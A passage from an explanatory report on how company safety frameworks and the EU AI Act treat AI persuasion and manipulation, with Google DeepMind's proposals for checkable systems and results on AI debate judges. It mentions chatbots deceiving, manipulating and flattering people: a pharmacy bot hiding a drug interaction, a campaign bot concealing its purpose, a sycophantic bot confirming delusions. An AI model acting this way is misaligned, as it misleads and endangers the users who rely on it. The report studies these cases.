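Companies also publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection, and they disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic said in the 2024 version of its policy, which it has since rewritten, that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model crosses this threshold if someone could use the model to systematically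 change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

A threshold this high is meant for disasters. A chatbot that moves opinion on a tax by 12 points, or persuades one man that two drugs are safe to take together, would probably fall far below it.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The main ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must also lead people to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or economic situation.

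The online pharmacy from earlier might well break this law if its chatbot hid a dangerous drug interaction to save a sale. The campaign chatbot in the disclosure experiment concealed its purpose and changed people's minds, but it is hard to say what significant harm a person suffers by coming to support a flat tax. When a sycophantic chatbot confirms a delusion, the harm can be terrible, but a court would have to decide whether a habit of agreeing, which nobody designed to deceive, counts as a manipulative technique. Article 5 therefore leaves out much of the influence in the persuasion experiments. Article 50 covers all of those chatbots, but it requires only the kind of notice that made no difference.

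### Google DeepMind's proposals

Marchal and colleagues propose going beyond labels and bans by making AI systems easier to check. When asked, a system would explain which sources it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would prove its conclusion wrong. Its interface would mark a scientific consensus differently from a claim pieced together from blogs. These marks could help users apply Lange's conditions for deference.

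Other proposals concern the sources AI systems learn from. Each system would carry a verifiable identity, and a signed record would show who made a piece of content and with what authority. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-vetted scientific, historical and cultural knowledge. By preserving evidence that does not depend on a chatbot's earlier answers, these collections might help break the loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled, in which the chatbot learns from people who learned from it.

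Marchal and colleagues present a framework but have not tested it on users. They acknowledge that people may ignore a long explanation or trust a system more just because it offers one, as some of the experiments on visible reasoning also suggest. They also suggest that when two AI systems disagree, a third could examine their records and decide between them. This resembles a debate with an AI judge, and Carro and colleagues found that debate does not reliably help such judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A third system with access to the records might do better than these judges, which saw only the arguments.
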